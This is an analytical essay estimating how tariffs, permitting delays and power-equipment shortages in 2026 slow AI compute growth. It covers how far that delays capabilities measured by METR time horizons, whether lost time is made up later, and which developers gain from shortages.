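The choice of baseline matters more than anything else when dividing up a shortfall. The table compares an assumed 2.5-fold growth in new compute in 2026 with what someone might have expected in January.

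| Expectation for 2026 | Expected growth | Shortfall in new compute | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2022 continues | 3.3-fold | 24% | 3.6 months |
| Growth of 2025 continues | 2.7-fold | 7% | 1 month |
| Trend since 2024 continues | 2.5-fold | None | None |

Most of the 3.6 months comes from including the exceptional year of 2023 in the trend, and no tariff or permit caused that.

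The effect of these frictions has to be estimated separately, by adding up the delays at each stage. Tariffs add at most half a month. Approvals add one to two weeks beyond the 2025 level, or 1.5 months in the high case. Late power equipment could add 1.2 months, but past trends already include part of that. The high estimates total about three months, and more typical ones total about one.

Even the three-month total is probably an overestimate. A site waiting for both a permit and a transformer is counted twice, and the approvals estimate relies on Sightline's sample, which overstates delays. The true effect could be close to zero if chip supply was the tighter limit throughout the year.

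Frictions could therefore explain all of a one-month shortfall. They could explain anywhere from none to more than four-fifths of the 3.6-month shortfall, with a central estimate of a little over a quarter. The range is so wide because nobody publishes a count of idle chips by cause.

Weak demand is unlikely to explain any shortfall. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The low vacancy rate in data centres also suggests strong demand.

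Finance may be a more serious constraint, especially from now on. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep growing at the same rate after that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. The effects of finance are also hard to separate from those of tariffs, equipment shortages and permitting delays, because a late site brings in no revenue until it opens and makes the next loan more expensive.

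The shortage of chip factories and memory may well be holding back more compute than tariffs, transformer shortages and permitting delays combined, since demand exceeds supply. But it doesn't belong in this estimate, because past sales already reflect limited factory capacity. It would create a new shortfall only if factory capacity began to grow more slowly than before.

Sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips should make the causes easier to distinguish. If growth in compute sold picks up once Nvidia starts to record those sales, the weak signs of slowing in 2026 were probably a lull between chip generations. If sales pick up but the capacity running at large sites does not, power and buildings are the more likely cause.

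## How far does slower compute growth delay AI capabilities?

A one-time delay in compute probably delays AI capabilities by somewhat less than its own length. If frictions put compute two months behind, capabilities end up one to two months behind, and a twelve-month compute delay sets them back roughly six to twelve months. The best-known model of this question predicts delays of four to seven years for some milestones, but those delays result from a lasting fall in the growth rate of compute, and there was little sign of that in 2026.

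### Measuring capability in hours

The model measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability. Length here means the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of their success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

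An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so it doesn't necessarily work for two hours. The test tasks are also tidier than most real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Because time horizons grew fairly steadily from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, a shorter horizon is easy to convert into months of delay.

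### How the model works

Whitfill and colleagues start from a simple equation:

time horizon = F(A × C)

A model's effective compute is A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is the compute used for training. Doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

Efficiency improves because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

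yearly growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here E is the compute spent on experiments and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. As A rises, the same experiments produce smaller percentage gains. Efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

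Now suppose that training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate g. Effective compute then grows at g × (1 + λ/β). If the function F is a power law with exponent γ, the result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factors multiplying g are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. These rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of 3.3-fold growth a year is about 1.8-fold a year, which compounds to 3.3-fold over two years. A time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

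In this model, a chip shortage therefore slows progress in two ways. Training runs are smaller, and researchers find fewer ways to get more out of each run. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by roughly 37%. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the two effects almost equally important.

The power law is an inference from two trends. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates, and the two rates were nearly the same. In this model, only a power law turns compute growth at a constant rate into time horizon growth at a constant rate.

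### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the power law holds, models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

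A single slope fitted to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

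This is decent evidence for the first equation, though it comes from only two families. The horizons were also fairly rough, since the researchers estimated most of them from other benchmarks and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR normally would. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence for or against the second equation, in which experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. That is the more disputed half of the model, and it rests on theory and on estimates from elsewhere.

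### Why month-long tasks slip to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

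In the model, AI then completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, but only about two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

The delays differ so much because more of the progress towards later milestones happens after compute growth slows. An AI reaches a given time horizon at 50% reliability before 80%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more. Longer time horizons also come later, so they are delayed more too.

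The flattening in the Llama data could mean a longer delay. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the returns to compute to diminish, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Because a small change in a curve estimated from 30 points more than triples the projected delay, the exact years in these projections deserve little weight.

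### Measured horizons in 2026

The projected slowdown starts around 2028, so measurements from 2026 can't test it. They can show whether AI was on the expected path before then, and it seems to have been ahead of it.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period, but every 130.8 days since 2023. A few weeks later, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model it replaced. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year already felt much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

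A faster start would remove most of the projected four-year delay in reaching month-long tasks at 50% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach that length in early 2028 at METR's long-run rate, or by mid-2027 at the faster recent rate. Both dates fall before or at about the time OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, so the slowdown would instead delay later milestones, such as tasks that take a person a year.

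METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and it released a harder set in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose with task length roughly as METR assumed. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the steady growth in the model's data may come from that easier range, in which case past growth slightly overstates how much more compute will extend horizons.

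In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human task times affect the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a model built on growth rates should be little affected. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent doubling time, that is an error of about five months, which is longer than any delay that tariffs, equipment shortages and slow permitting have plausibly caused so far.

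A harsher objection is that the benchmark tasks have little to do with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years even at the recent pace. If Naam is right, AI will reach month-long tasks in real research well after it reaches them on benchmarks. Slower compute growth from 2028 would then delay the real-research milestone more than the benchmark one.

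### Is compute or research labour the limit?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, not on researchers, and they acknowledge that this is contestable. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more chips. If that began, their model would no longer apply.

An appendix to the paper also accounts for labour. Using an estimate for OpenAI, it gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and gives experimental compute one-third. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With those numbers, halving compute growth lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still counts directly and the number of human researchers grew slowly compared with the number of chips.

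Research on individual discoveries suggests that compute matters less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original experiments used and how powerful the hardware was. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, needed one machine with eight chips from 2016. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

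Barnett then found that a legal cap of eight H100s per researcher would have prevented only about half of these discoveries. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have prevented only about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Whitfill and colleagues. Barnett measures how large an experiment has to be, while their model depends on how much experimenting a company does in total. A developer with 100,000 H100s for research could run 100 experiments at once on 1,000 chips each. If a friction takes away 10% of the chips, the developer can still run each experiment, but only 90 at a time.

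Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that an idea holds up at scale. They exclude the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and everything after pre-training. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the supply of new AI compute. At that rate, the median innovation would take around 1,000 H100s by 2028. This could mean that good ideas now need bigger experiments, or just that researchers use whatever compute they have.

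The strongest evidence that compute alone doesn't limit AI progress comes from Anthropic in 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On those central figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

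If compute were the only limit on algorithmic progress, extra AI labour couldn't have had this effect. The evidence is hard to check, however, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would presumably cover how far a shortage of experimental compute holds researchers back.

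Even so, the Anthropic result suggests that compute still matters a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour would double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

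On this account, ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, because labour can't fully replace compute. With the same equal weights, a company that lost 10% of its experimental compute would find new methods about 5% more slowly.

More direct measurements give smaller speed-ups, though they cover less of a researcher's job. In a July note, METR (2026) considered a report that Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code. If coding used to take half their time, a standard production function implies a 2.8-fold increase in research output. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The group using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older model.

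AI research still seems to depend on human judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. If AI can write and run experiments but can't choose good ones, companies will need either more human judgment or enough compute to try many mediocre ideas.

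The formula in the appendix gives a smaller slowdown if research labour grows faster. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If research labour also grows 4.6-fold a year, and a developer's research compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, halving the growth of that compute lowers the growth of time horizons by about 31%, compared with 45% in the paper.

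But AI systems that do research also need chips. If the slowdown also halves growth in the compute that runs them, the figure goes back up to about 43%. As AI labour replaces human labour, progress depends less on compute for experiments and more on compute for running models. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month, so the demand for chips to run AI researchers could soon be large.

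### A two-month delay and a twelve-month delay

Whitfill and colleagues modelled slower compute growth rather than a one-time loss of compute. If a one-time loss put compute two months behind schedule, capabilities in their model would eventually run two months late too, regardless of when a milestone was due.

Slower compute growth at first only makes training runs smaller, because researchers still have the methods they developed before the slowdown. With λ/β at 0.95, a two-month compute delay initially delays capabilities by about one month. That grows to about two months as researchers run fewer experiments and so find fewer improvements.

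How much slower compute growth eventually delays AI capabilities depends on which side is right in the dispute about labour. The table applies the appendix's formula, again assuming that research compute grows 3.3-fold a year.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Two-month compute delay | Twelve-month compute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 2 months | 12 months |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 1.7 months | 10 months |
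| Compute and AI labour growing 4.6-fold a year, labour unaffected | 1.2 months | 7 months |
| The same, but the chips that run AI labour are late too | 1.7 months | 10 months |

If AI labour grew tenfold a year despite slower compute growth, the delays would be about one month and six months. They wouldn't fall much further because capabilities depend directly on training compute, however good the researchers are.

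If time horizons double every seven months, a two-month delay in capabilities means that an AI that would have had a 12-hour horizon has one of about 10 hours instead. A twelve-month delay reduces it to under four hours. The same delay shortens the horizon more when progress is faster. With METR's recent doubling time of 130.8 days, the horizon would be under nine hours with a two-month delay and under two hours with a twelve-month delay.

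A lasting slowdown soon causes a longer delay than either case, as the next table shows. The table uses the version of the model in which compute alone drives research.

| Change in compute | Milestone due in 1 year | Due in 2 years | Due in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months late, same growth | 2 months late | 2 months late | 2 months late |
| Twelve months late, same growth | 12 months late | 12 months late | 12 months late |
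| Growth falls from 2.5-fold to 2.25-fold a year | 1.6 months late | 3 months late | 6 months late |
| Growth rate halves | 12 months late | 24 months late | 48 months late |

Within two years, even a small drop in growth, from 2.5-fold to 2.25-fold, sets compute back more than a one-time delay of two months. Whitfill and colleagues modelled a scenario much closer to the last row, starting in about 2028. It would therefore be a serious mistake to quote their seven years as the delay caused by a one-time tariff or a late transformer.

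On the figures above, tariffs, late power equipment and slow approvals delay compute by about one month, which delays AI capabilities by two to four weeks. In the worst case, the capability delay is up to three months.

### What capabilities did while frictions mounted

AI capabilities have improved so quickly over the past two years that a delay of a few weeks would not be visible in the data. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that month. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found that the best score had since grown almost twice as fast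 as in the two years before.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's Epoch AI newsletter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so growth of 14 points a year would have led to 168. The record was about 6 points higher, equivalent to roughly five months of progress at that rate. High scores don't settle how useful the models are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

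The trend already includes the effect of frictions, so judging whether they mattered requires comparing it with what would have happened without them. Companies were also learning to train reasoning models and handing more of their research to AI, and either change could easily have outweighed the loss of a month's compute. If frictions did cause a month's delay, the record would have been about 175 without them.

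No one could detect a difference that small, because one month of progress is 1.2 points on the index and the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone is 7 points wide. In the data behind the trend, Epoch AI gives an interval of almost 9 points for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The shape of the underlying trend is also uncertain. To test for acceleration, Epoch AI compared statistical models ranging from a constant rate of progress to exponential growth, and these imply different scores for late 2026.

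METR's estimate of the acceleration also depends on which companies it covers, falling from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The steadier acceleration appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

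The lag between buying chips and releasing a model also makes the effect hard to see. Chips take months to go into service, and training and pre-release testing take months more. The models that set records in 2026 relied heavily on chips bought in 2025 or earlier, when American tariffs exempted servers. The local rejections of 2026 mostly affect data centres due in 2028 or later, so they almost certainly haven't slowed any model released so far.

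## Is the lost time made up later?

Developers probably make up only a small part of the time they lose to tariffs, equipment shortages and slow permits. Catch-up, also called overhang, is faster progress after a delay, made possible by compute or ideas that accumulated during it. Most of these obstacles leave little of either to use afterward.

### What piles up during a delay

Of the resources that build up during a delay, chips are the easiest to put to use later. Suppose a site receives 100,000 chips on time but waits six months for a transformer. Once the transformer is working, the owner can switch on all the chips within weeks and reach the planned capacity. But the owner doesn't recover the six months of computing or the experiments it would have run in that time.

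Nobody knows how many chips are waiting like this. If chips take one quarter to start running, Epoch AI's figures imply that about 4 million H100-equivalents were being shipped, stored or installed at the end of 2025. Most of that is normal turnover, with new chips arriving as others start running, so it adds no extra compute unless the lag gets shorter. If the lag fell from two quarters to one, running compute would rise by about a third, a one-time gain of about three months' growth, and then grow at its usual rate again.

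Chips that were never made can't be released later. A shortage of packaging or memory leaves customers with unfilled orders and unspent money, and factories can make up the loss only by producing more than they would have without the shortage. Unfilled orders encourage them to expand, but a new factory takes years to build, and buyers can cancel their orders.

Because chips keep improving, a company that spends its budget a year late can buy about 50% more compute with it. But if many companies spend their delayed budgets while chips are scarce, they mostly bid up the price. And a company can't later spend money it has already paid in tariffs.

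Untested ideas accumulate when researchers lack the chips to try them. But a developer that can run only 90 of its 100 planned experiments will presumably drop the ten least promising, so the ideas left untested are worth less, on average, than the ones it tests.

### A model of catching up

The economist Li Gan has modelled catch-up in two papers from November 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Both measure capability on an index that starts at 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, and ends at 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer moves up the index at this speed:

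speed = φ × (x × K)^ε

K is the developer's total compute and x is the share it spends on capability research, so x × K is its research compute. The factor φ measures how productive research is with the current best model. It rises tenfold over the index in Gan's scenario, because better AI helps with the research. The exponent ε, an elasticity, measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed.

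In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year and research at any given capability becomes twice as fast. If compute arrives on schedule, a developer that spends half of it on capability research gets from capability 0 to 1 in 18 months. The 18 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Gan assumes the growth rate and how much extra compute speeds up research, and does not estimate either.

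Now suppose the developer does no capability research for the first 12 months, while its compute keeps growing. When it starts, it has four times the compute it would have started with, so it moves twice as fast. Its compute advantage shrinks at each later stage, and by the end it is only about 35% faster than planned. It covers the whole index in 11.2 months of work and finishes 5.2 months late.

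Gan points out that the developer could choose not to catch up. It could follow its original path exactly, a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for customers or safety research. How much time a developer makes up therefore depends partly on how it uses the extra compute.

Gan's paper on agreements shows the same effect with two countries that have both paused. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the capability at which the leader paused. If it resumes a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The capability gap is the same in each case, but the follower has more compute to close it the later it resumes. If its compute didn't grow during the pause, it would need 12 months whenever it resumed.

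### When the compute itself is late

With incidental frictions, by contrast, research usually continues, but the compute for it arrives late or grows more slowly. The table applies Gan's equation to both kinds of delay. The last column assumes a slower schedule in which the whole index takes at least three years.

| What happens | Milestone due in 6 months | Due in 12 months | Due in 18 months | Due in 36 months |
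|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops for a year, compute keeps growing | 9.3 months late | 7 months late | 5.2 months late | 2 months late |
| Research and compute growth both stop for a year | 12 months late | 12 months late | 12 months late | 12 months late |
| Research continues, compute runs a year behind schedule | 4.4 months late | 7 months late | 8.6 months late | 10.9 months late |
| Research continues, compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6 | 0.5 months late | 2 months late | 4.5 months late | 16.1 months late |

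When research stops but compute keeps growing, the delay shrinks over time because the developer has a stock of compute to use. When compute runs a year behind, the developer has no such stock, and the delay grows towards a full year. When compute grows more slowly, the delay starts small but has no upper limit. Gan finds a similarly small early effect in the paper on agreements, where halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its 12-month catch-up by only 1.3 months.

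These figures depend on the elasticity and on how fast compute grows, but not on how much AI speeds up its own development, since φ affects the original and delayed schedules equally. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the developer that stopped research for a year would finish 6.7 months late instead of 5.2. With fourfold growth and an elasticity of one quarter, it would finish 7.6 months late.

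Tariffs and chip shortages count as late or slower compute. The effect of a late electrical transformer depends on where the chips are. If they are already on site, the owner can switch them on when the transformer arrives, but if the supplier has sent them to another customer, the owner has to order again.

In Gan's model, if compute runs one month behind schedule, a milestone due in 18 months arrives about 20 days late. If research instead stops for a month while compute keeps growing, the same milestone arrives about 11 days late. For frictions of the size seen so far, the difference between the two cases is therefore small, at about nine days.

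Both papers assume that compute grows at a fixed rate whatever developers do, which Gan lists as a limitation. This assumption probably overstates catch-up after a deliberate pause, because a company that can't build better models has less reason to buy chips. It could understate catch-up after an incidental friction, since a developer that is short of compute and turning customers away has a strong reason to order more, and chipmakers can respond by expanding. That would shorten the delays from late compute, but only as fast as chipmakers can build factories.

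### Would a rebound be dangerous?

Some people worry that a delay followed by a jump is worse than steady progress. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from the research group AI Impacts, compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by an instant jump to the same point. In the second case, safety researchers have had less time with the most capable models, and governments have had less time to prepare. The post argues that time is most valuable when AI is close to being very dangerous, which is the period a jump would shorten.

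Gan's model has one risk for every month that a dangerous AI is in use and another for every step up in capability. A fast rebound after a delay reduces the first risk but not the second. Gan's full-speed scenario has a 75% chance of humans losing control of AI, a figure from the AI Futures Project that is much higher than most estimates. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels.

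A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because the developer spends the year running a more dangerous model. The benefit of the early pause also depends on the assumption that a step is no riskier when a developer takes it quickly. Haste could plausibly lead to skipped tests or missed warning signs, in which case the rebound could add more risk than the pause removed.

Competition makes a large jump less likely. A company with usable chips has a strong reason to use them before its rivals use theirs, so a large stock of unused chips can build up only if something holds back most of the leading developers at once. A ban could do that, but a transformer shortage hits different sites at different times, so the owners switch on their chips one site at a time.

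Research also has steps that a developer can't skip. AI Impacts notes that a huge training run goes better if the developer completed one a tenth the size a year earlier. Each run can take months, and its results shape the next one. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't replace the experience of building the intermediate models.

The post also says that overhang clearly doesn't apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive. A tariff that stays in place would do that. If the US government suddenly removed a large tariff, buyers could spend the savings on more chips, but only as many as the factories could supply.

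The length of the delay matters most. In Gan's model, a developer that resumes research after a one-year stop moves up to twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the stop. After a one-month stop, it moves at most 6% faster, which is unlikely to surprise safety researchers or regulators.

### Did growth rebound after earlier delays?

In other technologies, lost time has almost never been made up. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also from 2023, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external stopped progress, the key input kept improving, and growth was then unusually fast. He found one, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as war diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. Speeds then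 rose very quickly for two years, but didn't quite return to the old trend.

Heninger suggests that rebounds are rare because temporary bans seldom end completely, investors and talented people leave, and the paused industry buys less of the input, which slows the input's progress too. Those reasons fit a ban on AI better than they fit incidental delays, since a late electrical transformer eventually arrives and investors are still funding AI. A commenter on the AI Impacts post adds that AI might differ from most technologies because its bottleneck may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. But a chip shortage interrupts that fall in price.

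The shortage of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 is a more direct test. At the peak, buyers waited 8 to 11 months. The wait had dropped to 3 or 4 months by February 2024, according to TrendForce (2024), and to 8 to 12 weeks by April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*. If the industry made up the lost time, shipments should have grown faster once the wait got shorter.

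Nvidia's shipments of H100s and closely related H200s grew more slowly after the shortage than during it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 57,000 of these chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth, 7.5 times as many. Three quarters later, in the third quarter of 2024, it shipped 791,000, only 1.9 times as many as in the fourth quarter of 2023. These estimates are uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices, but even at the extremes of its ranges, the later growth was no more than about 2.6 times.

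OpenAI's compute shows no one-time jump either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had caught up in a burst in 2024, its compute should have grown unusually fast that year, but it grew slightly faster in 2025.

The shortage seems to have ended mainly because supply expanded. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Tom's Hardware also suggested that American export restrictions had freed up chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China, but this can explain only a small part of the increase in shipments. In Epoch AI's data, shipments of the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, fell by about 37,000 in the last quarter of 2023, while shipments of H100s and H200s rose by about 163,000.

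Some of the unfilled demand also disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* describes companies that sold spare chips or cut their orders once waits were shorter and chips were easier to rent. Companies building their own large language models still didn't have enough chips. A long queue can therefore overstate how much companies will buy when a shortage ends, though probably by less for frontier developers.

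The H100 shortage is an imperfect test because it came from a surge in demand rather than a cut in supply. The H100 was also new, so it had no earlier trend to return to. The best longer comparison is Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, close to the 2.5-fold growth in new AI compute since 2024. The very fast growth of 2023 could count as catch-up, as suppliers expanded to meet excess demand. In that case, they made up the lost time during the shortage and had little left to make up once it ended.

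## Which companies and locations gain from frictions?

Shortages favour the companies that can spend the most on compute, which in 2026 mainly meant OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Slow permits favour companies willing to build before they have approval, as xAI did in Memphis. But xAI now rents much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the company that builds fastest doesn't always use the chips itself.

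### How sellers share out scarce compute

Most scarce compute is sold through long contracts. Cloud companies like multi-year commitments because they can borrow against the contracts to build data centres. A customer that pays partly in advance also takes on some of the builder's risk. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis, which describes five-year contracts as typical. Meta ended 2025 with about $30 billion of non-cancellable commitments for 2026, not all of them for compute.

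Smaller buyers tend to get what larger buyers leave. At CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, two customers accounted for 65% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI.

Buyers without a long contract also pay more when prices rise. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

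The richest buyers will pay far more than the usual rate for chips. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, but in June it agreed to pay SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. Epoch AI presumes these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for which the going rate on a three-year contract was $3.30 to $3.96 an hour in August 2025. The deal may cover more than the chips, but few companies could pay close to three times the previous year's price.

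### Can the largest developers escape a shortage?

So far they have. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute available to the five best-resourced frontier developers, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8-fold |
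| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0-fold |
| xAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 3.1-fold |

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's clearly grew faster. The figures for Google and Meta are much rougher, because both also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations and don't publish the split. Together, the five companies had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the compute then running if chips take one quarter to install, and about half if they take two.

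Leading AI companies can keep growing during a shortage by outbidding other users for compute. Suppose a friction removes 10% of the world's compute, and two leaders that had expected to use 20% of the original total outbid others to get their full amount. The leaders pay more but lose no compute, while everyone else loses 12.5% of theirs. If the leaders had expected to use 80%, the other users would have to give up half of their compute, and many of them would presumably refuse at almost any price.

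Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the leading companies could run out of room to grow by increasing their share of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they reach about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they get there in three. A friction that slows the whole industry therefore also shortens the time during which the leaders can avoid the slowdown by taking a larger share.

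For the next couple of years, a general shortage will probably raise costs for OpenAI and Anthropic more than it delays them. Outbidding other buyers helps less when the delay is at one site. A company whose new campus is waiting for a substation can rent chips elsewhere, but only if someone has a large block to spare.
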